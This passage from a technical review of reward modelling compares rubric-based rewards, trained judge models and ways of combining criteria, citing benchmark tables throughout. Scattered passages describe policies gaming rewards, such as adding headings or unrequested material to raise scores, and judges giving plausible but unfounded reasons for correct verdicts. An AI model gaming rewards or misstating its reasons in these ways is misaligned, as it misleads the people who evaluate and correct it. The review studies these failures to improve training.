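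The table compares SVR with the alternatives. All rows except the last use GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. The last row is Skywork-Reward-V2, a strong scalar reward model with 8 billion parameters. The right-hand column averages the categories of RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench.

| Method | RubricBench | RubricBench, safety only | Ordinary benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human criteria | 83.1% | 92.5% | not tested |
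| SVR | 82.8% | 83.8% | 87.2% |
| Judge's own criteria | 59.0% | 48.8% | 78.5% |
| No criteria | 55.2% | 60.0% | 87.0% |
| Skywork scalar model | 61.0% | 77.5% | 90.3% |

SVR closes almost all of the gap between model-written and human criteria without requiring anyone to write criteria for each prompt. The bank also works with judges that weren't used to build it. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, SVR scored 80.3%, compared with 56.1% without criteria.

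The remaining gap of 0.3 points is too small to be reliable. Zhang and colleagues report 84.7% for the same judge with the human criteria, which would make the gap 1.9 points. SVR's score also varies with the number of criteria, from 81.2% to 82.8% across the seven settings tested, and was highest with six criteria.

Safety is a clearer weakness. RubricBench has only about 80 safety pairs, so the difference between 83.8% and 92.5% is just seven pairs, but the other benchmarks show the same weakness. On the safety part of RewardBench 2, SVR's learned criteria lowered the judge's score from 83.3% to 72.4%, while Skywork scored 96.7%. Criteria learned from preferences can only cover subjects that appear in the data, and HelpSteer3 contains few pairs in which the right answer is a refusal, so the bank has only 33 safety criteria.

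How Zhang and colleagues selected their pairs matters for all of these comparisons. They kept a pair only if the request was complex, the rejected response looked better on the surface, or judge models made at least two kinds of reasoning error when assessing the pair. Looking better meant being at least 1.5 times as long, better formatted or more confident in tone.

A reward model that prefers long, tidy answers will do badly on such pairs even if this bias helps it elsewhere. Without criteria, GPT-4o-mini scores 40.2%, which is below chance. The third condition selects pairs that judges had already misjudged, which also lowers the baseline that any new method has to beat. SVR's lead of almost 22 points over Skywork therefore measures how the two handle deliberately misleading pairs. On ordinary benchmarks, Skywork leads by 3.1 points with a far smaller model, and SVR scores only 0.2 points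 higher than its own judge does without criteria.

SVR made one gain that the average doesn't show. It scored 81.9% on the part of RewardBench 2 that tests precise instructions, compared with 67.5% for the judge alone and 64.1% for Skywork. One would expect a written criterion to help here, because the task is to check a stated requirement.

The selection also means that SVR may have succeeded by favouring shorter or simpler responses. With just one criterion per prompt, it still scored 81.5% on RubricBench. This is surprising because the criterion is a stock one, chosen based on the prompt's vocabulary, while Gemini 3 Flash needed more than two criteria written for the specific prompt to do as well. Many of the rejected responses are longer or more elaborate, so a criterion that penalises unrequested material could pick the right response just because it is shorter or simpler. Always choosing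 the shorter response would be a useful baseline, but neither paper includes one.

There is some evidence against this explanation. NVIDIA's scalar model trained on the English part of HelpSteer3 favored long answers, so SVR's training data doesn't obviously lead to a preference for brevity. But HelpSteer3 is also one of RubricBench's sources. Sun and colleagues removed the 4.9% of training examples whose text overlapped with the test sets, but SVR still learned from the preferences of the same pool of raters who labeled some of the test pairs. The experts who wrote the human criteria did not have those preferences to learn from.

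### Writing new criteria for each prompt

A shared bank of criteria can include "covers every point in the request", but it is unlikely to include one written for a report on a particular drug's approval history. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) instead train a model to write a rubric for each question given to a "deep research" system, which searches the web and writes long reports.

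The team produced 5,651 research questions and had AI systems write two reports on each. Three experts from a pool of 16 chose between the reports, and the majority decided. The rubric generator, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, reads only the question and writes criteria with weights. A judge model grades each report on every criterion, and the report's score is the weighted average

S = (w(1) × v(1) + … + w(K) × v(K)) / (w(1) + … + w(K))

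where v is the grade, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The generator earns +1 if the experts' preferred report scores higher and −1 if it doesn't. An AI judge also grades how sensible the rubric looks, and there is a penalty for broken formatting. GRPO then reinforces the rubrics that earned more than the others written for the same question.

| Source of the rubric | Accuracy on unseen questions |
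|---|---|
| One general rubric written by people | 48.8% |
| GPT-5, asked for a rubric | 60.8% |
| Qwen, trained to imitate GPT-5's rubrics | 59.6% |
| Qwen, rewarded for rubrics that an AI judge likes | 61.5% |
| Qwen, rewarded for matching human choices | 64.8% |
| Qwen, rewarded for both | 65.7% |

The human choices account for most of the improvement. With about 565 test questions, the 0.9-point gap between the last two rows could easily be due to chance. GPT-5 scored 60.3% when it graded each report without a rubric, so its own rubrics added almost nothing.

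The generator may have more room to improve than Lv and colleagues suggest. They treat 71.4%, the rate at which two of their experts agreed, as its practical upper limit, but the generator has to predict the majority vote of three experts, which is a steadier target. All three experts agreed on 57.8% of the pairs and split two to one on the rest, so the average expert matched the majority about 86% of the time, though this figure is raised by each expert's own vote counting toward the majority.

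The learned rubrics helped more when used as a training reward. A research system scored 41.8 on a benchmark of reports before training, 43.4 after training with GPT-5's rubrics and 49.3 after training with the learned ones. An AI judge also grades that benchmark, so the improvement doesn't show that people prefer the reports.

In *CDRRM*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) let the generator read both responses before it writes a rubric. To make the training data, a large Qwen model analyses each response on the qualities that matter for the prompt and quotes a passage to support each point. It then turns the differences between the two analyses into a short rubric. The team keeps the rubric only if a judge using it reproduces the human choice. An 8-billion-parameter model learns to write such rubrics from 3,000 examples.

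With these rubrics, an untuned 8-billion-parameter judge averaged 85.8% on three benchmarks. It scored 76.4% with no rubric and 79.0% with rubrics from a generator trained without the analysis step. Increasing the data from 1,000 to 12,000 examples raised the score only from 85.6% to 86.0%.

The generator writes more specific criteria when it sees the responses. In one example, a user asks for an executive summary of a website, and the longer response breaks off in the middle of a sentence. The generator writes that the answer must not be cut off, which few people would think to put in a rubric beforehand. But the criteria then depend on which two responses are being compared. A group of eight responses contains 28 pairs, each of which could get a different rubric, so the results would not combine easily into the single reward per response that GRPO needs. SVR and the generator from Lv and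 colleagues avoid this problem by fixing the criteria before comparing responses.

*Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) applies the same ideas to images, without training a generator. A model that can read images proposes five rubrics for each labeled pair, tests whether each one reproduces the human choice, and revises or discards those that don't. It then merges the remaining rubrics into one organised rubric for the whole task, such as generating or editing images. Every prompt in a task gets this same rubric, although the paper describes its rubrics as prompt-specific, so the method is closer to SVR's bank than to a generator. The rubrics raised the accuracy of three AI judges by 1.7 to 6.3 points across four benchmarks.

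### Does a criterion explain the choice?

In the study of personal memory, the number of headings in a response had the largest weight (0.65), followed by the response's relative length (0.57) and the relevance of the personal facts (0.39). People may like headings, or they may have chosen responses for being thorough, and the more thorough responses may have tended to have headings. The regression can adjust for the other criteria on its list, but not for unmeasured qualities.

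SVR has the same problem with code. Of its 159 criteria for code, 118 concern format, such as whether the code sits in a properly marked block. Sun and colleagues say that choices between code responses in HelpSteer3 often depend more on presentation than on correctness, so tidy code that doesn't work can score higher than plainer code that works. The bank also has no criterion for whether a response did the task. When a user asked for a polished version of a self-introduction, SVR preferred a bulleted list of suggestions to the rewritten text. A developer can at least find this gap by reading the bank and fill it by adding one sentence, which isn't possible with a scalar model.

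The criteria that SVR uses for a prompt often have little to do with its subject. Code and science make up almost half of RubricBench, yet by the paper's count the selector chose criteria labeled as code or science only 34 times out of 45,693. Criteria labeled as safety or general quality made up 64% of the selections. (Six criteria for each of 1,147 pairs would give only 6,882 selections, so the proportions are more informative than the counts.) SVR still picked the right response for 83.4% of the code pairs. Perhaps "all claims must be accurate" is enough to make a capable judge check a program. If so, the criterion makes the judge look harder but would not explain much about why a rater preferred one program to another.

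SVR and the human criteria also make mistakes on mostly different pairs. Both were right on 798 pairs, only SVR was right on 152, only the human criteria were right on 155, and both were wrong on 42. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 33. Two accurate accounts of the same raters' reasons would probably be wrong together more often, since both would tend to be wrong where the raters were careless or divided.

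Liu and colleagues say that CDRRM identifies the causal factors behind a preference, but their evidence shows only that the rubrics predict the label. Removing criteria and checking whether accuracy drops doesn't identify the causal factors either, because when criteria overlap, one can be removed without affecting the prediction, even if it is the one that people cared about. When Liu and colleagues deleted criteria at random from an earlier rubric dataset and retrained the reward model, accuracy changed by at most 0.42 points.

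Raters' own explanations are a better source. HelpSteer3 includes a written reason for each comparison, which SVR doesn't use. A developer could check how often these reasons mention what a criterion describes, which would expose some criteria that predict preferences only by accident. But people don't always know why they preferred something, and a rater who prefers an answer because it is longer may sincerely call it "more helpful".

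The most direct way to test whether a criterion influences raters is to change only the feature it describes. For example, a developer can add headings to a response, leave the other words unchanged, and have new raters compare each version with the same rival. If the version with headings wins more often, headings influence the choice, and the developer can decide whether to reward them. If the win rate doesn't change, the criterion's weight comes from something that usually accompanies headings, and a policy trained on it would learn to add headings that don't help the reader. Accuracy is harder to test this way because correcting a fact often changes the response's length and tone too. Raters would then need to see several differently worded corrections of the same mistake, so that the new versions share only the correction.

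## Training a judge model that explains its verdict

A generative reward model, often called a judge, is a language model that writes an assessment of one or more responses, then gives a score or picks a winner. It can work from a fixed rubric, but it usually comes up with its own criteria as it reads. Writing lets it work through a proof or check a claim in steps, whereas a scalar reward model must do so in a single pass. Developers can also read the assessment, although it may not be what produced the verdict.

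### From a prompt to a trained judge

The simplest judge is an existing chat model with a prompt that asks which of two responses is better. *RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured how much training adds to this. Its prompt tells the judge to first classify the task as chat or reasoning. For reasoning tasks, such as mathematics and code, the judge solves the problem itself and compares both responses with its own solution. For chat, it writes a weighted rubric, justifies the weights and compares the responses on each item. In both cases, it then gives its verdict as A or B.

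In the first of two training stages, the judge learns to imitate about 8,700 assessments written by stronger models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the first drafts, and about a quarter of them reached the wrong verdict. For those, OpenAI's o3 received the correct verdict and wrote a new assessment to match it.

The second stage trains the judge as the policy, using reinforcement learning on 64,000 pairs with preference labels. The judge writes seven assessments of each pair, and each assessment gets a reward of +1 if its verdict matches the label and −1 if it doesn't. GRPO turns these rewards into advantages by subtracting the mean of the seven and dividing by their standard deviation. If five of the seven match, those five get an advantage of +0.63 and the other two get −1.58. Nothing the judge writes before the verdict affects the reward.

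The table shows what each step added for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model.

| Judge | RewardBench |
|---|---|
| Prompt only | 85.8 |
| Reinforcement learning | 89.5 |
| Same, with instructions to write a rubric | 90.1 |
| Same, with separate instructions for chat and reasoning | 90.8 |
| Same, after imitating stronger models (RM-R1) | 91.4 |

To test whether writing assessments improves the judge or the labels alone explain its scores, Chen and colleagues trained the same model on the full data to output only the verdict. It scored 90.9 on RewardBench, almost level with RM-R1, but fell further behind on RMB (65.9 against 73.0) and on RM-Bench, which tests small differences in content (75.4 against 79.1). These two judges also differ in training method. A cleaner comparison uses only the 8,700 imitation examples. Learning the full assessments averaged 79.2 on the three benchmarks and learning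 only the verdicts averaged 76.6, so writing helps by two or three points.

### DeepSeek-GRM

RM-R1 can only compare two responses. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepSeek-GRM, a judge that gives each response its own score from 1 to 10, so it can grade one response or rank many. The judge writes a set of principles for the prompt, critiques each response against them, then lists the scores.

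The team started from Google's Gemma-2-27B. The first stage mixed 1.07 million ordinary instruction examples with 186,000 assessments written by another DeepSeek model. The team discarded assessments that reached the wrong answer, along with questions that the model got right all three times. For some assessments, the team included the right answer in the prompt, and the model sometimes took a shortcut to that answer in its critique.

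DeepSeek then trained the judge with reinforcement learning on 237,000 examples. The reward was +1 if the judge gave the best response the highest score, with no tie, and −1 otherwise. The two stages took about 35 hours on 128 A100 GPUs. DeepSeek needed a fairly strong KL penalty (β = 0.08, compared with 0.001 for RM-R1) because with weaker penalties the judge tended to collapse on a few kinds of test.

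The model averaged 66.1 across RewardBench, RMB and the two PPE sets with only the instruction data, 68.8 after the first stage and 69.9 after both. A version that didn't write principles averaged 67.5.

### Several assessments and a vote

A scalar reward model always gives the same response the same score, but a judge that samples its words with some randomness writes a different assessment each time. A developer can therefore collect several assessments and combine them, which DeepSeek-GRM does by adding up the scores. If three assessments give response A scores of 6, 6 and 9 and response B scores of 7, 7 and 5, A wins by 21 to 19, although B scored higher in two of the three. Adding scores also breaks many of the ties that a ten-point scale produces.

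Liu and colleagues also trained a filter, which they call a meta reward model. It predicts whether each assessment's verdict is correct and keeps for the vote the half it rates most likely to be correct.

| Assessments per question | Average score, plain vote | Average score, filtered vote |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.9 | not applicable |
| 8 | 70.6 | 72.0 |
| 32 | 71.0 | 72.8 |

With the randomness switched off, a single assessment scores 69.9. Voting over eight assessments improves on that by 0.7 points, and voting over 32 improves on it by 1.1. The gain from voting looks larger, about three points, when measured from a lower starting point. The filter adds more than voting does, and it is itself a scalar model with 27 billion parameters.

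Voting helps so little because the judge tends to repeat its mistakes. If each assessment were right 68% of the time and the errors were independent, a majority vote of nine assessments would be right 87% of the time.

Liu and colleagues also report that the 27B judge scored 88.5 on RewardBench with 32 votes, about the same as the 88.4 a 671B judge scored with a single assessment. The larger model was trained without reinforcement learning and on only 50,000 sampled assessments, so the comparison is weak evidence on whether more votes can replace a larger model.

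### Position, self-preference and style

Judges have some faults that a model scoring one response at a time can't have. The best known is a preference for whichever response comes first. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, showed judges pairs of similar answers in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65% of cases and favoured the first answer in 30%. For Claude-v1, the figures were 24% and 75%. Those models are long obsolete, but swapping the order is still the standard test.

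The usual correction for position bias is to run every comparison in both orders and call it a tie when the verdicts disagree, which doubles the computation. DeepSeek shuffles the responses before each assessment in a vote, so that a preference for one position affects every response about equally. Some of Chen and colleagues' prompts tell the judge to ignore order, length and names, which requires no extra runs but doesn't guarantee that the judge will ignore them.

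Judges may also favour their own answers. In the same 2023 study, GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10% higher than human judges did, and Claude-v1 about 25% higher. GPT-3.5 did not favour its own, and the researchers thought their data too limited to establish whether judges have this bias. The obvious precaution is to use a judge from a different model family than the policy.

Style misleads scalar models too, but it misleads a trained judge less. In RM-Bench's easy pairs, the right answer has the more elaborate style, and in its hard pairs the wrong answer does. INF-ORM, a 70B scalar model, fell from 91.8% on the easy pairs to 44.8% on the hard ones, while the best 32B version of RM-R1 fell from 89.5% to 76.7%. Being able to write out a judgment isn't enough to prevent a large drop, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet with only a prompt fell from 73.8% to 45.9%.

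### A right verdict with a bad reason

A judge choosing between two responses is right half the time by guessing, whereas a model solving a mathematics problem rarely guesses the answer because so many are possible. Suppose the judge can properly assess 60% of the pairs and guesses on the rest. It will be right on 80% of all pairs, and a quarter of those right verdicts will come with a worthless assessment. Every right verdict earns +1, so training reinforces the worthless assessments along with the good ones.

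The training data can make this worse. Chen and colleagues found that in about 30% of the Skywork preference collection, the rejected responses consistently contained a formatting marker that the chosen ones lacked. A judge could have learned to reject responses with the marker and give a plausible explanation about clarity, so they removed that part of the data.

A subtler problem is that RM-R1 makes a factual mistake in their own showcase example. A user asks for the symptoms of sickle-cell disease. Response A lists eleven symptoms without explanation, and response B gives seven with explanations. A judge trained without the imitation stage weights relevance most heavily and picks A. RM-R1 gives accuracy the largest weight, 40%, and picks B, which matches the label. Chen and colleagues praise it for catching factual errors in A, but one of the two errors it names is vision loss, which sickle-cell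 disease can cause by damaging the retina.

The written explanation may have little influence on the score. DeepSeek also trained a hybrid model, CLoud, that writes a critique and then produces a score through a separate layer. Across repeated samples, the critiques varied a lot but the scores barely changed, and averaging eight scores gained only 0.3 points.

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) measures how well a judge's reasons match the reasons people gave. Training on verdicts alone lowered this agreement. Adding a reward for matching human reasons raised it from 25% to 37%, though most human reasons were still unmatched. R-Align (2026) similarly uses a second model to compare the judge's reasons with reference ones.

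If the policy is trained only on the verdict, a bad reason behind a correct verdict does no immediate harm. But a judge that was correct by luck or by a shortcut can't be relied on to judge new kinds of responses correctly. Bad reasons also mislead developers who read the assessments to find out what the policy is doing wrong.

### Learning from human critiques

HelpSteer3's raters explained their choices in writing, which makes it possible to reward a judge model's written assessment as well as its verdict. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* does this directly with RC-GRPO, but needs a human critique for every training pair. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) avoids this requirement by using a second model, MetaRM. MetaRM learns from pairs with human critiques to predict the reward an assessment would get from being compared with the critique. It then supplies that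 reward for pairs that have only a label. An assessment with the wrong verdict gets no credit for its reasoning.

Both methods boil a human critique down to one number. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, keep it as a list of points. Their training set has 12,000 pairs with human critiques from HelpSteer3 and 48,000 with only a preference label. A helper called MetaCritic has two parts. The first reads the prompt and both responses and lists the key points that a good critique should make. It learns this from lists that a large Qwen model extracted from the human critiques. The second part checks the judge's critique and marks each point as matched, missing or incorrect. With m, u and e as the three counts, the critique's score is

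q = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

A critique that matches three points, misses one and gets one wrong scores 6/9, or 0.67. If it had left out the point it got wrong, it would have scored 6/8, or 0.75, so a misstatement lowers the score more than an omission does.

The judge's reward is −1 for a malformed answer, 0 for a wrong verdict and 1 + λq for a right one, where q is the critique's score and λ sets its weight. The critique's score therefore affects the reward only when the verdict is right. This lets the judge keep learning when every verdict in a group is right, whereas ordinary GRPO learns nothing from such a group because all the rewards are equal. With λ = 1 and critique scores of 0.8, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4, the rewards are 1.8, 1.6, 1.6 and 1.4. Li and colleagues subtract the mean without dividing by the standard deviation, so the advantages are +0.2, 0, 0 and −0.2.

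When every verdict in a group is wrong, the judge retries one of its assessments. It is given the key points and which of them it missed or got wrong, but not the right verdict. If the new verdict is right, the new assessment replaces the old one, so the judge can learn from the group. After training, the developer discards MetaCritic and keeps only the judge.

The table gives the average over seven benchmarks for two judges, a 4B Qwen3 model and a 12B Gemma 3 model.

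| Training | Pairs used | Qwen3 4B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, prompt only | 0 | 62.9 | 63.1 |
| Imitating human critiques | 12,000 | 61.4 | 65.2 |
| GRPO on verdicts only | 60,000 | 65.9 | 67.4 |
| RC-GRPO | 12,000 | 65.9 | 66.6 |
| MetaRM | 60,000 | 66.3 | 67.2 |
| EnGRICH | 60,000 | 69.2 | 70.3 |

The two earlier methods did no better than rewarding verdicts alone, although RC-GRPO matched that result with a fifth of the pairs. EnGRICH scored about three points higher than rewarding verdicts alone with both models.

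The three-point gain probably doesn't come from the human critiques alone. When Li and colleagues applied the critique reward and the second tries only to the 12,000 pairs that had human critiques, the Gemma judge averaged 67.4, the same as with verdicts only. When they trained the part that lists key points on the human critiques and then froze it, the average was 66.7. The gain appears when that part keeps learning on the other 48,000 pairs. There it is rewarded for producing points that separate critiques with right verdicts from critiques with wrong ones, so the training signal is again the preference label. A point such as "B is better organised" would score well simply by revealing the winner. The human critiques still matter as a starting point, since results improved steadily as their number rose from zero to 12,000. The points may also reflect the judgement of the large Qwen model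 that extracted them.

The critiques did improve. With the critique reward removed, 25.8% of the Gemma judge's correct verdicts came with a critique that mostly failed to match the human one, compared with 17.1% under the full method. GPT-5.5 judged whether the critiques matched. Some of the mismatched critiques may give sound reasons that the human rater didn't think of.

Li and colleagues also used the Gemma judges to train a 4B Qwen policy for 100 steps. On IFEval, which checks whether responses follow precise instructions, the policy's score rose from 84.8 to 87.1 with the EnGRICH judge and fell to 83.7 with the verdict-only judge. On Arena-Hard, it rose from 15.2 to 21.4 with the EnGRICH judge and to 19.2 with the verdict-only judge. They didn't train a policy on a scalar reward model, so these results can't show whether the written critiques were worth generating.

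A reward model can also rewrite a response instead of critiquing it. In *Sequence to Sequence Reward Modeling*, Zhou, Ji and colleagues trained a model on ordinary preference pairs, with no written reasons, to turn the rejected response into the chosen one. The policy gains reward for words the model would keep and loses it for words the model would change. In a test on summarising dialogues, training with a scalar reward model raised the average length of a 2B policy's summaries from 147 to 162, while training with this model raised it to 149.

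### Against a scalar model of similar size

DeepSeek's own comparison is the best controlled. DeepSeek trained a scalar Bradley–Terry model from the same Gemma-2-27B, using all the compatible data. Both columns show results without voting.

| Test | Scalar model | DeepSeek-GRM |
|---|---|---|
| Code with checkable answers | 68.8 | 50.1 |
| Mathematics with checkable answers | 73.2 | 68.8 |
| PPE human preferences | 68.3 | 64.7 |
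| RewardBench safety | 75.7 | 88.0 |
| RMB harmlessness, pairs | 51.0 | 76.1 |
| Average of the four benchmarks | 68.6 | 69.9 |

The averages are close, but the two models fail on different tasks. The judge's accuracy is about chance on code, as the scalar model's is on harmlessness. Liu and colleagues suggest that the scalar model picks up hidden features of correct solutions, while the judge has to work through each solution and isn't good enough at it. The judge's accuracy across all the checkable tasks rose from 59.8% to 91.6% when it was given the right answer to compare with. RM-R1 addresses the same weakness by solving the problem before judging, and its best 32B version reached 91.8% on RM-Bench's mathematics pairs, compared with 71.4% for the best scalar model.

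Small judges do less well. The 7B RM-R1 built on an ordinary Qwen model averaged 73.9 over RewardBench, RM-Bench and RMB, while Skywork's 8B scalar model averaged 77.5. The 32B versions averaged above 81 and beat every scalar model in the comparison, including the 70B INF-ORM at 78.8. The base models and training data differ, so size isn't the only explanation for the gaps.

OPRM, the one-pass model from *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences*, also achieves comparable gains without writing anything. On the same four benchmarks, its 7B version scored 70.4, against 69.9 for DeepSeek-GRM without voting, and its 32B version scored 74.2, against 72.8 for DeepSeek-GRM with 32 assessments and the filter. However, OPRM has the advantage of a newer base model.

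A judge that explains its verdict requires much more computation than a scalar model. To score eight responses to one prompt, a scalar model needs eight passes. A judge that compares every pair generates 28 assessments. At 300 tokens each, that is 8,400 tokens, and the tokens within each assessment are generated one at a time. Liu and colleagues concede that this hinders large-scale use in reinforcement learning. Chen and colleagues propose having the judge evaluate one batch while the policy generates the next, which shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the computation.

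Part of a judge's advantage can also be lost when it is used to train a policy. In *RRC*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a scalar model and a judge from the same 3B Llama model on the same preferences. The judge was clearly better at picking the preferred response in a pair, but most of that advantage disappeared when they used its probability of preferring a response as the reward for training a policy. Once a judge has written out why A is better, it is nearly certain to answer "A", so a slightly better response and a much better one both get a reward close to 1. Wang and colleagues build the reward from rankings instead.

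## Turning structured scores into a training reward

Developers have to reduce a rubric's verdicts, a judge's rankings or the separate dimensions of the General Preference Model (GPM) to one reward per response, or to a choice between two responses, before a policy can learn from them. Most take a weighted sum of the scores. Others let the judge combine the criteria, make some criteria compulsory, count wins, or normalise each score separately before adding.

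### The weighted rubric reward

Suppose a user asks how to treat a sprained ankle, and the rubric lists two things to include and one fault to avoid:

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Says when to see a doctor | 5 |
| Explains how to rest and ice the ankle | 3 |
| Gives advice the user did not ask for | −2 |

The reward is the share of the total weight that the response earns:

reward = (|w(1)| × q(1) + … + |w(m)| × q(m)) / (|w(1)| + … + |w(m)|)

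Here q is 1 if the response meets the criterion (or, for a fault, avoids it) and 0 otherwise. A response that says when to see a doctor, leaves out rest and ice, and sticks to the question scores (5 + 0 + 2)/10 = 0.7. The same response with unrequested advice added scores 0.5. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses this form and words each fault as something the response avoids.

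Another common version subtracts the fault's weight, divides by the sum of the positive weights only, and sets negative scores to zero. The same two responses then score 5/8 = 0.625 and 3/8 = 0.375. Unless a score is set to zero this way, the two versions are equivalent under GRPO, because they differ only by a constant and a scale factor, which its normalisation removes. But a response that meets neither positive criterion scores 0 whether or not it commits the fault, so the fault goes unpenalised.

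The weights matter more than the choice between these versions. Suppose the policy adds a passage on rest and ice that strays into how to choose running shoes. The response now meets both positive criteria but also commits the fault, and its score rises from 0.7 to 0.8. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) notes that rubrics list many things to include but few to avoid, because nobody can list every way to go wrong. It has the judge raise the weight of each fault until committing it lowers the score by at least as much as meeting more criteria could raise it. With a weight of 4 on the fault, the added passage would lower the score from 0.75 to 0.67.

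### Asking the judge for one grade

The judge can also read the whole rubric, weigh the criteria itself, and give a single grade. Gunjal and colleagues compared the two approaches by training a 7B Qwen policy with GRPO on about 20,000 medical prompts and, separately, on about 20,000 science prompts. OpenAI models wrote a rubric for each prompt from a reference answer. GPT-4o-mini then either checked each criterion, with the results combined into a weighted sum, or graded the response from 1 to 10 against the whole rubric.

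The single grade did best overall. Compared with a judge that graded from 1 to 10 without a rubric, it produced relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, and up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. GPT-4o-mini also scored the HealthBench responses, so part of that gain may come from learning to produce responses that this judge scores highly.

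A smaller experiment, with training and test prompts both from HealthBench, separates the rubric from the reference answer behind it:

| What the judge sees when it grades | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| The response only | 23.9% |
| The response and a reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric written from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| A rubric written by people | 34.8% |

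Of the 12 points between the first row and the best one, 7.8 come from showing the judge a reference answer and 4.2 from turning that answer into a rubric. The exact weights seem to matter little here. Removing the labels that marked criteria as essential, important or optional raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8%, and removing the faults left it at 37.2%. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered it to 34.9%.

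A single grade also takes less compute, because the rubrics average seven or eight criteria and the judge no longer checks them one at a time. But the developer can no longer see or change how the judge weighs the criteria against each other.

### Requirements that other points cannot offset

In a weighted sum, a response can make up for missing the most important criterion by meeting several easy ones. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tests how much this matters in medicine by changing only how the reward combines the criteria. It trains a 4B Qwen policy and evaluates it on HealthBench with two kinds of criteria. The first kind is specific to each conversation, like the criteria used in training. The second kind, which training left out, consists of criteria that physicians agreed on, such as whether the response states an emergency referral clearly.

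The paper's own method, ProRubric, sorts a checklist into two to five groups that follow the stages of a consultation. A response earns a group's weight only if it meets all of the group's criteria. Each group also has a failure clause that cancels this credit if the response makes a specified error, such as delaying urgent care.

| How the reward combines the criteria | Physicians' criteria | Conversation-specific criteria |
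|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Groups that must be met in full, original wording | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall grade for the checklist | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

The weighted sum does worst of the four rewards on both measures, which agrees with Gunjal and colleagues' result. A version of ProRubric that gave partial credit within each group scored 36.3 on the physicians' criteria, so all-or-nothing credit doesn't explain the difference. With all four rewards, the policy still scored well below the untrained model on those criteria. A high score in one group can still offset a low score in another, so adding material can still raise the reward. In science, rearranging the original criteria recovered at most 3.2 points, while ProRubric's rewritten groups recovered 7.5.

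*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses a stricter rule that sets the whole reward to zero when a response fails any essential criterion or only partly meets two or more of them. The other criteria count only if the response passes. This stops the policy from making up for a missed requirement by doing well on other criteria, but if all eight responses to a hard prompt fail, they all score zero and the policy has nothing to learn from. When ProRubric put every criterion into a single group, about two thirds of the sampled groups of responses received identical rewards.

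A developer can also make one reward conditional on another. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained models on mathematics with one reward for correct answers and another for keeping responses short. Brevity is easier to learn, and the models often optimized for it even when correctness had a larger weight. Giving the length reward only when the answer was correct worked better than raising the weight on correctness. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) extends the idea to whole rubrics by recording which criteria depend on others.

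### Checklists against reward models

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) uses rubric scores to choose training pairs. A 72B Qwen model wrote a weighted checklist for each of 130,000 user instructions, after seeing responses of varying quality. It graded two new responses from 0 to 100 on every item, averaging 25 attempts per grade. Programs helped check items such as required keywords. The response with the higher weighted average was labeled as preferred. The researchers kept the 40% of pairs that differed most on at least one item and used DPO to train a 7B Qwen policy on them.

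For comparison, they trained the same policy on winners chosen by Skywork's 27B scalar reward model, by the ArmoRM reward model, and by the 72B judge without a checklist.

| Benchmark | Before training | Skywork | ArmoRM | Judge alone | Checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 77.3 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 75.2 | 78.6 |
| InFoBench | 78.1 | 82.0 | 83.5 | 76.1 | 84.1 |
| FollowBench | 71.4 | 69.5 | 70.4 | 70.3 | 75.3 |
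| Arena-Hard, corrected for style | 42.8 | 50.3 | 46.4 | 44.4 | 48.4 |
| AlpacaEval, corrected for length | 36.2 | 41.5 | 38.1 | 33.4 | 37.1 |

The title overstates the results. Checklists win on the first three benchmarks, which resemble checklists because they test whether a response meets a set of stated requirements. Skywork's scalar model wins on the two general benchmarks. The fairest comparison is with the 72B judge grading without a checklist, since the same model did the grading in both cases. Checklists win that comparison on all five benchmarks.

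DPO trains the policy only on which response won, not on the individual grades. The grades help choose the winner and find pairs that differ clearly on some checklist item. In early runs, the policy sometimes wrote an overview of a response instead of the response itself. The researchers therefore added a maximum-weight item to every checklist, requiring the response to address the request directly and leave out unnecessary material.

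### Rewards built from comparisons

A judge that is better at comparing responses than at grading them can compare them on each criterion. *Open Rubric System* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026) has an untrained judge identify the differences between two responses and write weighted criteria for that pair, following fixed guidelines. The judge scores each criterion from −2 (the first response is much worse) to +2 (much better), and a formula outside the judge takes the weighted average. Suppose the weights are 5, 3 and 2, and the first response is slightly better on the first criterion, much worse on the second and equal on the third. It scores (5 − 6 + 0)/10 = −0.1 and narrowly loses. Programs separately check requirements such as word counts, and failing one can either disqualify a response or lower its score.

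Jia and colleagues pick one response in a group at random and compare the others with it, which avoids comparing every pair. But each pair gets its own criteria, as in CDRRM, so two responses in the same group can be rewarded under different rubrics.

A judge's probabilities made poor rewards, so Wang and colleagues built RRC, which counts wins instead. In one version, a response's reward is the number of other responses in its group that it beats. In the other, it is the number it beats from a fixed set of anchor responses generated by a reference policy. The judge can vote several times on each comparison. When the verdicts within a group form a cycle, RRC looks for a ranking that contradicts as few votes as possible.

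The table shows an 8B Llama policy that reasons before answering, trained with 8B reward models.

| Reward | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard v2 | WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar model's score | 33.2 | 7.4 | 49.8 |
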